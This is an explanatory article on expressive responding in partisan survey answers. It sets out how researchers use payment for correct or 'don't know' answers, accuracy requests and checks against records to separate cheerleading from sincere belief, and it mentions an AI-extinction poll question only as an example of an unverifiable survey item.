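# Expressive responding: partisan survey answers, payment for accuracy, and questions about AI catastrophe

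## What is expressive responding?

Expressive responding means giving survey answers that are more partisan than the respondent's underlying perceptions, which are the information and impressions held in memory. Political scientists use the term mostly for factual questions, on which American Democrats and Republicans often give different answers. It covers both people who lie to support their party and people who arrive at a convenient answer without noticing how they got there. Researchers have run experiments on it since 2004, mostly by paying some respondents for correct answers, and they still disagree about what the results show.

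The standard example comes from the 1988 National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters. At the end of Ronald Reagan's eight years as president, the survey asked whether unemployment and inflation had gotten better, stayed about the same or gotten worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 percent, and inflation from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. More than half of strong Democrats said that inflation had gotten worse, and fewer than 8 percent said that it had gotten much better. Among strong Republicans, 13 percent said it had gotten worse and 47 percent said much better. On unemployment, the two groups were 0.715 points apart on a scale from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better), over a third of its length.

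The partisan gap is the difference between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answer to the same question. Its direction changes with the president's party. In the same survey's 2000 questions about the Clinton years, strong Republicans gave the gloomier answers on the economy, crime and the budget deficit. A lasting difference between the parties, such as Democrats living in places with fewer jobs, would not produce this reversal.

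Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, took these figures as support for an older idea. Campbell, Converse, Miller and Stokes had argued in *The American Voter* (1960) that party loyalty acts as a "perceptual screen": people tend to see what favors their party. To say when learning is biased, Bartels needed a picture of unbiased learning, and he took it from Bayes' rule. In a simple version of the model, a person's new belief is an average of the old belief and the new evidence, each weighted by its precision (the inverse of its variance). If a Democrat and a Republican hold different beliefs with equal firmness and then see the same evidence, the distance between them becomes

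new distance = old distance × p / (p + e)

where p is the precision of the old beliefs and e that of the evidence. The fraction is always below 1, so they must move closer together. Evidence three times as precise as the old beliefs cuts the distance to a quarter. Bartels looked at surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly and found that the parties' views of presidents often moved in parallel where this model predicts convergence.

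The unemployment and inflation questions were meant to answer the obvious objection that Democrats and Republicans rate the same record differently because they want different things from a president. Different values cannot explain a disagreement about whether unemployment or inflation went up or down.

Bartels's argument also depends on treating survey answers as reports of beliefs, with some measurement error, as he does in his analysis of the repeated interviews. If some Democrats knew in 1988 that inflation had fallen but said otherwise, the gap in answers was wider than the gap in perceptions, and researchers could not have detected this from the survey.

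The 1988 figures are also unusually large. In their review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Lenz (2019) call that year a high point for the gaps on the unemployment and inflation questions. They cite Gaurav Sood's finding that the average gap was 15 percent across the survey's factual questions about recent conditions between 1988 and 2008. So the gap to be explained is usually modest, though it is sometimes much larger.

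### Five routes to one answer

Suppose an interviewer in 1988 asks Ellen, a strong Democrat from an Ohio steel town, whether unemployment has gotten better or worse since 1980, and she says "worse". Her answer has at least five possible explanations.

| Source of the answer | What Ellen perceives | What she believes | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief from different information | The mill closed, friends lost their jobs, and the local paper covers little else | Unemployment has risen | Worse |
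| Deliberate misreporting | News reports that the national rate has fallen | Unemployment has fallen | Worse |
| Congenial inference | The mill closed, but her cousins in Columbus found work easily | Unemployment has risen, because only the mill came to mind | Worse |
| Partisan guessing | Nothing about unemployment; she knows that Reagan is a Republican | Very little; a hunch that workers do badly under Republicans | Worse |
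| Careless or joking answer | Any of the above | Nothing in particular, as she has not considered the question | Worse |

If Ellen sincerely believes her answer, any bias in it arose before the interview. She may have chosen news that suits a Democrat, a possibility Bartels raises, or she may just live in a town where the mill closed. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, don't count an answer as expressive if it is based on sincerely held impressions, even if the person's politics made those impressions one-sided and the answer is wrong.

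Deliberate misreporting is also called partisan cheerleading. Ellen knows the better answer but doesn't give it, perhaps because she dislikes saying something good about Reagan's economy, or because she uses the question to express disapproval. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber, who coined the name in 2015, model her choice as a trade-off between the pleasure of cheering and the reward for honesty.

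Congenial inference is reasoning toward a preferred answer without lying. Following the psychologist Ziva Kunda, Bullock and Lenz distinguish an accuracy motive, the wish to answer correctly, from directional motives, the wish to give a particular answer, correct or not. A directional motive can make Ellen search her memory unevenly, so that she remembers the mill but not the cousins. It can also lead her to a rule of thumb, roughly "choose whatever makes Reagan look bad unless the contrary evidence is overwhelming". Either way, she may believe the result is her honest opinion.

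Readers of polls can easily mistake partisan guessing for expressive responding, because the two look almost the same from outside. Suppose that Ellen has no impression of unemployment but badly wants to be right. If she thinks Republicans generally manage the economy poorly, "worse" is her best guess. Bullock and Lenz point out that wanting to be accurate can therefore produce a partisan gap even when respondents have no desire to cheer for their party. Malka and Adelman don't count such honest guesses as expressive responding, but they do count it when a respondent knows she has no idea and picks her party's answer because it feels good.

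Guesses are probably common. Malka and Adelman describe research from 2020 in which Matthew Graham asked people how certain they were of their answers. Even when the truth was unfavorable to a respondent's party, wrong answers that favored it were more often low-certainty guesses than high-certainty beliefs. But stated certainty can't establish whether a particular respondent believes her answer, because someone who exaggerates her answer to support her side can exaggerate her confidence too.

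Careless answers, unlike the rest, can shrink the gap between the parties. If a tenth of each party picks options at random, those answers average out to the same value in both groups and the gap shrinks by a tenth. Carelessness widens the gap only when one party is more careless than the other. Jokes tend to widen it because people usually make them at the other side's expense. A Democrat who ticks the most absurd charge against a Republican president for fun adds to the gap just as a cheerleader does, and differs only in motive.

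There is little evidence on how common such answers are, but an experiment that Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks ran in January 2017 gives a rough indication. They showed people two photographs of crowds, one plainly larger, and asked which contained more people. According to Malka and Adelman's summary, 3 percent of those who had not voted in the 2016 election chose the wrong photograph. Non-voters can have party loyalties too, so some of that 3 percent may have been cheering for their party.

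Correct answers can be expressive too. A Republican in 1988 who said that inflation had gotten much better was right, but that answer also favored his party. He might have said the same thing if inflation had risen.

### How people construct an answer

In most rows of the table, Ellen has a belief before the interviewer speaks. Two influential books, John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) and Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski's *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), cast doubt on this. On their account, people seldom look up a stored opinion. They interpret the question, recall some relevant considerations, form a judgment from those and fit it to the options on offer. A consideration can be anything that seems to bear on the matter, such as a headline, a cousin's new job or a general view of the president.

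People recall only a sample of what they know, and the sample depends on circumstances. Ellen might think of the mill if she drove past it that morning, or of her cousins if they telephoned the night before. Earlier questions in a survey can also affect what people recall. Bullock and Lenz cite older studies which suggest that partisan gaps on factual questions may be larger right after a question about vote choice or another heated political matter. A question about voting brings the parties to mind, though it gives respondents no information about unemployment.

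This makes it hard to say what Ellen really believes. Bullock and Lenz define a belief as a probability distribution over the possible answers, and a person believes a statement if more than half of the probability falls on it. Ellen might put 55 percent on "worse" on Monday and 45 percent on Tuesday, without learning anything in between. She would then believe it on Monday but not on Tuesday, and there would be no reason to treat one day's view as more real than the other's.

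Malka and Adelman concede that if people assemble their beliefs while answering, it is not obvious what it means to believe one thing and say another. People can still lie, though. Someone who has never wondered whether Barack Obama is the Antichrist can conclude within a second that he is not, and then tell the interviewer that he is. Bullock and Lenz use this case to show that an answer can be insincere even when the belief it contradicts is brand new. Insincerity is harder to define for less outlandish questions, where the respondent has mixed impressions and no firm conclusion to contradict. The definition of expressive responding therefore compares the answer with underlying perceptions. Ellen, for example, has her memories of the mill and of her cousins on both days, even if she does not hold the same verdict on both.

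### What a poll reader can conclude

Pollsters have often overlooked expressive responding. In 2010 Harris Interactive, a polling firm, reported that 24 percent of Republicans said Obama "may be the Antichrist", and told readers that its results gave "the actual percentages of adults who believe these things are true". Some of those respondents may have meant it, but the poll provided no way to distinguish them from people who were insulting a president they disliked.

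Ordinary economic polls raise the same problem in a milder form. YouGov's *Americans are worried about inflation* (2026) reports that in a poll that May, 87 percent of Democrats said the economy was getting worse, compared with 53 percent of Republicans who do not support Trump's MAGA movement and 20 percent of those who do. The two Republican groups belong to the same party and live in the same economy, but loyalty to Trump may affect how his supporters see that economy or what they tell a pollster. The gap may also arise because Republicans who lose faith in the economy stop calling themselves MAGA supporters.

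Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Pew Research Center found in January 2026 that 49 percent of Republicans rated the economy positively, up 13 points since the previous April. It also found that nearly all of the change in public opinion over those months came from Republicans and people who lean Republican. They may have noticed improvements that Democrats missed, or they may have become more eager to say something good about a Republican president.

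What to expect next depends on which explanation is right. Daron Shaw, a Republican pollster, said in Fox News' *Economic gloom, Trump ratings signal tough GOP midterm path* that polarization makes it hard to imagine a turnaround that could convince Democrats that Trump's policies are working. If Democrats' answers are sincere, he is describing people who are hard to persuade. If some of the answers are cheerleading, Democrats could notice a recovery and still give pollsters the same answers.

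Misreporting is less worrying for democratic accountability than congenial inference. A voter who knows that unemployment fell can still reward the president for it, whatever she told an interviewer. With congenial inference, the bias that shapes her answer may also shape her vote. A survey that captures this bias would then indicate fairly well how she votes, but not what she has seen and heard. It is unclear whether guesses matter for accountability, because a belief that someone makes up for an interviewer may not affect anything else she does.

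Some survey questions have no official statistics to check answers against, such as "What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by the year 2100?" This is a question about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster caused by AI. It is also an unincentivized question, meaning that respondents earn nothing for their answers. Suppose a man who describes himself as worried about AI says 30 percent. He may have weighed the arguments and arrived at that number. He may think 5 percent but say 30 because he wants governments to regulate AI companies and thinks 5 sounds too low to persuade them. Frightening stories may have come to mind first, or he may have no idea and repeat a figure that worried people tend to give. A sceptic's answer of zero is open to the same doubts. Either of them might give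 a different number if accuracy were rewarded.

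## How does paying for correct answers reveal it?

In a pay-for-correct design, researchers choose some respondents at random and pay them for each correct answer, which gives them more reason to be accurate. The rest answer the same questions without pay. Because assignment is random, the two groups should have about the same information and party loyalties. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers are closer together in the paid group, part of the gap in the unpaid group came from something other than differences in information.

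A partisan gap that remains even when respondents are paid for correct answers is harder to interpret. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem with a model of how respondents choose their answers and two experiments based on that model.

### A model of the choice

Suppose the interviewer lets Ellen, the Ohio Democrat, say only that unemployment has gotten "worse" or "better" under Reagan. "Worse" is her congenial answer, meaning the one that reflects well on her side or badly on the other. Let p be the probability she assigns to "worse" being correct, so she assigns 1 − p to "better."

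Ellen can get three things from an answer. She likes giving answers that are probably true, and the model sets this satisfaction equal to the probability itself. If the researchers pay an amount I for a correct answer, she also expects to earn I times that probability. Finally, the congenial answer gives her a bonus c, her taste for cheering, whether or not it is correct. The totals are

value of "worse" = (1 + I) × p + c

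value of "better" = (1 + I) × (1 − p)

All of these quantities share one unit, the satisfaction of giving an answer she is certain is right. A payment of I = 1 is therefore worth as much to her as that satisfaction. She says "worse" when its value is at least as high as that of "better", and rearranging the two lines shows that this happens when c is at least

c* = (1 + I) × (1 − 2p)

If p is above 0.5, the threshold c* is negative and Ellen says "worse" even with no taste for cheering, because she believes it. If p is below 0.5, she thinks "better" is more likely to be correct, and c* is how strong her taste for cheering must be for her to say "worse" anyway. Paying for correct answers multiplies c* by 1 + I.

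The table shows what Ellen does if c = 0.5. Each cell gives the value of "worse" and then the value of "better".

| p, her probability that "worse" is correct | Unpaid | Paid, I = 1 | Payment needed for an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 against 0.9 | 0.7 against 1.8 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.8 against 0.7 | 1.1 against 1.4 | More than 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 against 0.55 | 1.4 against 1.1 | More than 4 |
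| 0.5 | 1.0 against 0.5 | 1.5 against 1.0 | No payment is enough |

At p = 0.3, Ellen cheers when nobody pays her and answers honestly when I = 1, which is the change the experiments look for. At p = 0.1, she is sure enough that unemployment fell to say so without payment. At p = 0.45, she still leans toward "better", but switching would raise her chance of being right by only ten percentage points, so only a very large reward would make up for the lost pleasure. At p = 0.5, she gains nothing by switching, so she says "worse" however much she is offered.

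The model treats p as fixed before Ellen answers. A real respondent who hears that correct answers earn money may think for longer and remember the cousins who found work easily, which would change p. So a gap that shrinks under payment is consistent with both deliberate misreporting and congenial inference.

The formula allows three explanations for a gap that survives payment. First, the parties may sincerely disagree, with each side giving the answer that favors its party a probability above 0.5, even if only as an honest guess. Second, the two sides may share a belief but enjoy cheering for their party so much that the payment doesn't make up for giving it up. Third, both sides may have no idea of the answer. In that case p is close to 0.5 for everyone, and even a slight wish to favor one's party decides the response, so the surviving gap would not be evidence of opposing convictions.

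### Paying people to say "don't know"

Bullock and colleagues saw that researchers could also identify ignorant respondents by paying them to admit their ignorance. Let D be the value to Ellen of saying "don't know", which is the payment for that answer plus whatever satisfaction she gets from admitting ignorance rather than being wrong. D does not depend on p or c, because "don't know" can't be incorrect and isn't a way to cheer for a party.

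She prefers "don't know" to "better" when D is larger than (1 + I)(1 − p), and she prefers it to "worse" when D is larger than (1 + I)p + c. Rearranged, the two conditions are

p > 1 − D / (1 + I)

c < D − (1 + I) × p

and she says "don't know" only if both hold. The working paper illustrates this with I = 1, a payment of 0.75 for "don't know" and a satisfaction of 0.5 from admitting ignorance, so D is 1.25. The conditions become p > 0.375 and c < 1.25 − 2p. Consider a Democrat with p = 0.5 and a mild taste for cheering, c = 0.2. "Worse" is worth 1.2 to her, "better" 1.0 and "don't know" 1.25, so she admits that she doesn't know. Payment for correct answers alone could never have moved her. Ellen, with c = 0.5 and the same p, values "worse" at 1.5 and goes on cheering.

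The working paper gives a different formula for the second condition, in which the threshold for c is D divided by p(1 + I). That formula does not follow from the utilities. At p = 0.375 it gives a threshold of 1.67, but "better" and "don't know" are then both worth 1.25 and "worse" is worth 0.75 plus c, so Ellen becomes indifferent at c = 0.5, which matches the subtraction. According to the paper's text, she is indifferent between all three answers at that point, so the printed formula is probably a slip. The experimental results do not use the formula, so they are unaffected.

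The payment for "don't know" has to be high in this example because there are only two other answers, so a blind guess is right half the time. If a blind guess were right one time in six, someone who had no idea and cared only about the money would choose "don't know" for a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

### The 2008 experiment

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2008, in a YouGov/Polimetrix internet survey with a sample built to resemble the adult population. They assigned 312 people to an unpaid group and 314 to a paid one, and analyzed the 419 who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. Each correct answer gave a paid respondent one more entry in a drawing for a $200 Amazon gift certificate, and the researchers told them the average chance of winning was about 1 in 100. Everyone had 20 seconds per question and no "don't know" option.

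Ten of the questions had some partisan bearing, such as whether inflation had risen under George W. Bush, how old John McCain was, and whether fewer American soldiers had died in Iraq in the first half of 2008 than in the second half of 2007. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (most favorable to Republicans) to 1 (most favorable to Democrats). In the unpaid group, the gap between the parties ranged from 0.239 on the change in Iraq deaths to zero on the budget deficit, which about nine in ten members of each party correctly said had grown.

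Eight questions showed a statistically detectable gap in the unpaid group, and the main analysis uses only those. Their average gap was 0.118 of the scale without payment and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55 percent. Choosing questions this way slightly biases the result toward a larger reduction, because a gap that is large partly by chance in one group will tend to be smaller in another.

The effect of payment also varied widely around the average. Payment narrowed the partisan gap on all eight questions, but the change was clearly larger than chance would produce only for estimates of Bush's approval rating, where the gap disappeared. On inflation, the gap fell only from 0.201 to 0.175. With about 400 respondents per question, the experiment was too small to show whether answers about inflation were really harder to shift.

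The rewards were small. Suppose that answering all twelve questions correctly (the ten partisan ones and two about obscure history) would raise a respondent's chance of winning from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, adding $2 to their expected winnings. Each correct answer would then be worth about 17 cents. Bullock and colleagues conclude that more than half of the gap may come from people who value a congenial answer at less than that. This assumes that respondents were reacting to the money. People can also infer from the offer of a prize that the researchers care about accuracy, and some may have responded to that alone.

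Payment also weakened the link between factual answers and votes. In the unpaid group, respondents whose answers were one standard deviation more favorable to Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Obama. In the paid group, they were 13 points more likely. If this result holds up, researchers who use ordinary survey answers to explain votes are mistaking some expressions of party loyalty for beliefs, and they will overstate how much beliefs about facts affect votes.

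### The 2012 experiment

The 2012 experiment added payment for "don't know". Bullock and colleagues recruited participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and analyzed 795 Democrats and Republicans. All participants first answered five questions with no reward for accuracy. They then received their instructions and answered the same five questions again, along with two new ones.

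The 89 partisans in the control group got a flat bonus of 50 cents. Another 327 earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, with the rate set at random for each person. The other 379 had the same offer but could also choose "don't know" for 20, 25 or 33 percent of what a correct answer paid.

Participants answered by dragging an arrow along a line. On the question about unemployment under Bush, for instance, the line ran from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 4. An answer counted as correct if a bar below the arrow covered the true value.

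On the ten questions that had shown a partisan gap in the opening round, the average gap was 0.145 of the scale in the control group. It was 60 percent smaller (0.058) among people paid for correct answers, and about 80 percent smaller (0.028) among those who could also earn money for answering "don't know". On the unemployment question, these gaps correspond to about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

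These figures all come from the 2013 working paper. The abstract of the published version, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015), also reports that small payments "sharply diminish the gap". Bullock and Lenz give the published version's unpaid gaps as 12 and 15 percent of the scale, close to the working paper's 0.118 and 0.145.

The control group is the weak point of the 2012 experiment. It had only 89 partisans, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.20. The gaps on the same ten questions in the opening round averaged only about 0.087, and against that baseline, payment for correct answers removed a third of the gap rather than 60 percent. Bullock and colleagues have a reason to prefer the control group, since a comparison with the opening round would mix the effect of payment with the effect of answering some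 questions a second time. On the two questions that were new to each participant, the gap was 0.109 in the control group and 0.047 with payment for correct answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants were much more willing to admit ignorance when they were paid for it. About 48 percent of answers were "don't know" in the group paid for that response, compared with 15 percent in a group that had a "don't know" button but received a flat fee. Even when "don't know" paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer, 46 percent of answers were "don't know". The bar covered at most a sixth of the line, so a random guess would succeed about 17 percent of the time. Anyone who could rule out even a fifth of the line would have had a 21 percent chance and earned more, on average, by guessing. Many participants evidently thought they could not do even that, though some may have preferred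 a guaranteed few cents or wanted to save effort.

Bullock and colleagues infer that at least half of the partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers comes from people who are aware that they don't know the answer. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, Bullock said more strongly that with the slightest encouragement to say "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses".

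Much of this collapse comes from how the researchers scored "don't know." They placed every such answer at the same point on the scale for both parties, on the reasonable ground that someone who says "don't know" has given up the chance to cheer. But if a random 48 percent of answers moved to that point and the rest stayed the same, the gap would fall from 0.058 to 0.030, almost exactly what the experiment found. The people who still gave an answer were therefore about as divided as before. This fits the opening-round results, in which participants who later chose "don't know" were about 13 percent further from the truth than the others, but no more or less partisan.

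The result is still informative about the people who took the money. Someone who gives up a party-friendly answer for a few cents probably was not convinced of it, though an ordinary poll would have counted it as a belief. The result is less informative about the other half, who may have been sincere or may have cared too much about their party to take the money.

### Did payment bring out the truth?

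If paid respondents looked up the answers, the gap would close, but this wouldn't show what they had believed beforehand. The time limits made looking things up difficult, and Bullock and colleagues also checked for it. In 2008 they asked for the price of gold on a particular day in 1980 and the year of Bangladesh's independence, which few people know but are easy to look up. Only 1 and 3 percent got these right, with no difference between paid and unpaid respondents. In 2012 they asked participants at the end whether they had looked anything up, after promising that the reply would not affect their bonus. Twenty of the 795 admitted to it, for fewer than 1 percent of all questions.

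Paying for correct answers did not make the answers more accurate, which is further evidence against cheating. In 2012, payment brought Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together, but the average distance from the truth was 0.28 of the scale in both the control group and the group paid for correct answers. The model can easily explain this if the parties share a mistaken belief, because honest answers would then converge on that belief. Bullock and colleagues also suggest that people may have had such vague beliefs, and so little interest in cheering for their party, that they were in effect guessing within some range.

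Neither explanation describes a well-informed partisan who withholds the right answer until someone pays for it. Some partisans may do this, but if many did, paying for correct answers should have improved accuracy. Accuracy was much better where "don't know" also paid, with an average distance of 0.13, but the researchers counted every "don't know" as perfectly accurate. Scoring about half the answers that way would by itself reduce the average distance from 0.28 to roughly 0.15.

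### Do larger payments do more?

According to the model, a larger payment should shrink the gap further, because respondents must then value cheering for their party more to keep giving the answer that favors it. The researchers could test this in the 2012 experiment because they assigned payment rates at random.

| Payment per correct answer | Estimated gap | Reduction from the control group |
|---|---|---|
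| Flat fee only | 0.145 | |
| $0.10 | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| $0.25 | 0.053 | 0.092 |
| $0.50 | 0.049 | 0.096 |
| $0.75 | 0.084 | 0.061 |
| $1.00 | 0.029 | 0.116 |

Paying 10 cents per correct answer narrowed the partisan gap by most of the amount that $1 did. The gap kept narrowing up to 50 cents, widened again at 75 cents and was smallest at $1. Most of these differences could easily be noise, because each reduction has a standard error of more than 0.03. The researchers had also assigned fewer people to the two highest rates to save money. The difference between 10 cents and $1, the lowest and highest of the five rates, is only marginally significant, even in a one-sided test. Larger payments for "don't know" did not reliably narrow the gap more either. The gap fell most when "don't know" paid 33 percent of the correct-answer rate and least when it paid 25 percent, but the effects of the three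 "don't know" rates are statistically indistinguishable.

If the point estimates are right, paying $1 for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know" would eliminate the gap. But this result comes from adding two imprecise estimates, so it would be unwise to rely on it. The data fit the idea that most people who cheer will stop for a very small payment, but they also fit the idea that the amount hardly matters because people respond to hearing that accuracy counts.

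### Money against a polite request

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested that possibility by paying some respondents for correct answers and only asking others to be accurate. They used two surveys by Knowledge Networks, a firm that recruits a national panel by dialing random telephone numbers and supplies internet access where needed. This makes its samples better suited to national estimates than volunteers on Mechanical Turk. In the fall of 2004, 618 people completed a survey in which a randomly chosen group earned $1 per correct answer. In the spring of 2008, 1,511 people completed a second survey. A third of them could earn $2 per correct answer, and another third saw a message, partly in red type, saying that it was "really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can".

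Each survey asked five questions about economic conditions, such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. Some were multiple choice and others asked for a number. Respondents never learned how close a number had to be to earn the reward (Prior, Sood and Khanna 2013, an earlier draft of *You Cannot be Serious*). There was no "don't know" option, and the instructions encouraged people to guess.

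Prior and colleagues used a different measure from the gap that Bullock and colleagues used. They sorted each partisan's answer into one of three groups: correct, wrong in a way that suited the respondent's party, or wrong in a way that did not. When Bush was in office, a Republican who estimated unemployment too low made a congenial error, and so did a Democrat who estimated it too high. They defined partisan bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. People who know little about the economy should err in both directions, so their errors should cancel out.

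Across both surveys, unpaid partisans made congenial errors in 39.6 percent of their answers and uncongenial errors in 28.1 percent, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment cut the bias by almost half, to 6.1 points. The estimated reduction of 5.4 points is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.6, but it is close to what Bullock and colleagues found with other questions and samples. Both results are well above the average reduction across all payment studies, which is about a quarter of the gap according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, a summary of a reanalysis by Matthew Graham.

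The request reduced the bias about as much as the money did. In the 2008 survey, the bias was 9.9 points among people who received neither, 3.8 points among those who could earn $2 per answer and 3.4 points among those who saw the message. Each group had around 200 partisans, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference between the money and the message. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether 17 cents, or any other sum, measures what a congenial answer is worth to people. Some respondents in the prize draw might have changed their answers if the researchers had merely asked. A request also costs nothing and doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. That would be useful for a question about human extinction, since nobody could be paid if it happened.

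However, the message did not make people more accurate. Without it, 33.2 percent of answers were correct, compared with 33.5 percent with it. Paying for correct answers helped somewhat more, raising the share over both surveys from 32.3 to 36.5 percent. With the message, respondents made fewer errors that favored their own party but more that went against it. Prior and colleagues think some of them overcorrected, distrusting the party answer they were about to give and going too far the other way. If overcorrection is common, a shrinking gap can overstate how much expressive responding there was, because some people are moving away from an honest guess.

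The 2008 survey also varied how political the questions sounded. Half of the respondents saw each question with an added reference to President Bush. In the model, the reference could raise c, by reminding people whose record was at stake, or shift p, by offering the president's party as a clue. With the reference, the bias was somewhat larger, and money and the message had about half as much effect as without it, although this difference in effect could easily be due to chance. Prior and colleagues advise survey researchers to leave such references out of factual questions.

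The effect of incentives depended on political knowledge, which bears on the role of ignorance. Respondents had taken a test of general political knowledge earlier in the 2008 survey. Money and the message both reduced the bias among those with high scores but made no difference among those with low scores. The best-informed partisans gave the most biased answers when they had no incentive, but were no more biased than anyone else when they had one.

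The model predicts this pattern if people who know little about politics also have p close to 0.5 on economic questions. These people may well have wanted the $2 but had no better answer to switch to. Prior and colleagues suspect that paying for "don't know" answers would have reduced the bias among these respondents too.

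## What do studies that pay nothing show?

Payment can change answers without making anyone more honest, so researchers have also looked for expressive responding without offering money. They have good evidence that some people knowingly give false answers, but on several topics they have found no expressive responding.

### The inauguration photographs

One approach is to ask a question that no honest person could get wrong. On Donald Trump's first full day in office in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest crowd ever. Photographs plainly showed a larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017). They showed everyone a photograph of each crowd, and asked half of them which president's inauguration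 each one showed and the other half which photograph had more people.

| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Nonvoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

By party rather than vote, about 15 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats chose the smaller crowd on the second question.

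We can learn little about honesty from the answers to the first question, because a Trump voter who had never seen the photographs could sincerely guess that the bigger crowd was Trump's. The second question requires no knowledge, because the answer is in the picture. Even if 2 or 3 percent of Trump voters were careless, like the other respondents who got it wrong, the wrong answers from about another 12 percent are hard to explain except as deliberate misreporting.

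Willingness to cheer may have been more common than that, because respondents could favor Trump on the second question only if they recognized which photograph was his, and some could not. Schaffner and Luks reported in their journal article the following year that the wrong answer was especially common among partisans with more interest in politics, who were probably the most likely to recognize the photograph.

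However, a Trump voter who chose the photograph with the smaller crowd may still have believed that Trump's inauguration drew more people. He may have trusted the press secretary, suspected that the photograph was misleading and answered about the event itself. His answer would then reflect what he believed about the inauguration, even though it misreported what he saw in the picture.

In *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the study in October 2019 with 1,018 people recruited through Lucid, an online survey platform. Unlike the original, the replication was pre-registered (the researchers committed to their plan in advance), according to the conference poster *Do people lie about their beliefs to express support for their in-group?* Republicans again chose the smaller crowd more often than Democrats did, though the effect was weaker than in 2017.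 The controversy may have mattered less to people by then, or fewer of them may have recognized the photographs.

Dolan (2024) reports in *Expressive responding* that strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who only leaned Republican. People who chose it were also more likely to endorse the claim that Obama is the Antichrist. We should expect this if some respondents use any question about Obama to insult him. Careless clicking could also produce it, since someone who picks answers at random will get the photographs wrong and endorse absurd claims. But careless clicking would not explain why Republicans made the mistake more often than Democrats.

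This design works only if nobody could sincerely give the wrong answer. Few political questions meet that condition, and both studies used the same two photographs. The studies also could not detect cheerleading by Democrats, because the correct answer suited their side.

### Voters who denied voting by mail

Researchers can also catch false answers by checking them against a record of what each respondent did. Florida's public voter file lists whether each person voted by mail or in person. Florida Republicans had long voted heavily by mail, and in the 2016 general election they cast nearly 60,000 more mail ballots than Democrats did. In the spring and summer of 2020, Trump repeatedly attacked mail voting as an invitation to fraud.

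For *The Effects of Elite Cue-Taking* (2021), Smith, Shino and colleagues emailed about 150,000 registered Florida voters between July 21 and August 1, 2020. They asked which method people usually used to vote and which they planned to use in November, then checked the answers against the voter file. More than 11,000 people responded, of whom 4,141 had voted by mail in both the 2016 and 2018 general elections.

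About one in four Republicans in this group said they did not usually vote by mail, compared with 10 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of independents. Among Republicans who supported Trump, the share was nearly one in three. These figures come from the researchers' own summary, Good Authority's *Do you usually vote by mail?* (2020). If Republicans would otherwise have made this mistake as often as Democrats, something else led about 15 percent of the Republicans in this group to give that answer.

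People can honestly disagree about what "usually" means. A woman who voted in person for thirty years and then by mail in two general elections could reasonably say that she usually votes in person. The researchers answer that this doesn't explain why Republicans would read the question that way more often than others. They also repeated the analysis with people who had voted by mail in both the general elections and the August primaries of 2016 and 2018. After adjusting for party, age, education and other characteristics, their estimates imply that the odds of denial were about three times as high for Trump supporters as for others in the full group, and about seven times as high in the stricter group. The second figure is imprecise, but if the vague wording explained the difference between Trump supporters and others, that difference should have been smaller in the stricter group.

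Among people who habitually voted in person, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to misstate how they voted, so Republicans do not seem to have worse memories for voting in general.

A mismatch with the voter file shows that an answer is wrong, but not that the respondent knew it. In the 2021 draft, Smith and colleagues deliberately wrote "misremember" and "misrecall" rather than "misreport". The published version, *Lying for Trump?* by Shino, Smith and Laura Uribe, is more confident. Dolan (2024), in *Study reveals “lying for Trump” trend among mail-in voters in Florida*, quotes their conclusion that Trump supporters "were lying for Trump".

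The best evidence for the stronger wording is that Trump supporters who followed political news closely misstated their voting method about 12 percentage points more often than those who followed it less closely. Ordinary forgetfulness should not be worse among people who follow politics. Congenial inference is still possible, because someone who has heard for weeks that mail ballots are crooked may more easily remember her trips to the polling station, but this explanation is hard to believe for someone who had voted by mail in four statewide elections in a row.

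Trump supporters were also more likely to say they would vote in person in November and then vote by mail instead. This is weaker evidence of lying. Three days after the survey closed, Trump tweeted that Florida's mail voting was safe and encouraged people there to request a ballot. Some of his supporters may have meant what they said in July and changed their minds when he did.

Only 7.5 percent of the people the researchers emailed completed the survey, so the exact shares may not hold for all Florida mail voters. The method also requires a behavior that the state records and that a party leader has attacked, and few behaviors meet both conditions.

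### Asking people to be honest

Most beliefs leave no record to check, but researchers can ask a randomly chosen group of respondents to answer honestly or accurately, or to pledge to do so, and see whether the answers of different parties' supporters move closer together. As with payment, a smaller gap could mean less lying or more careful thought. But unpaid respondents have less reason to look up answers, and they gain nothing by guessing what the researchers believe.

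That last advantage matters for conspiracy theories and rumors. Someone who thinks the government helped arrange the September 11 attacks will not expect a university to pay for that answer. If researchers paid for correct answers, she might give the official account for the money without believing it.

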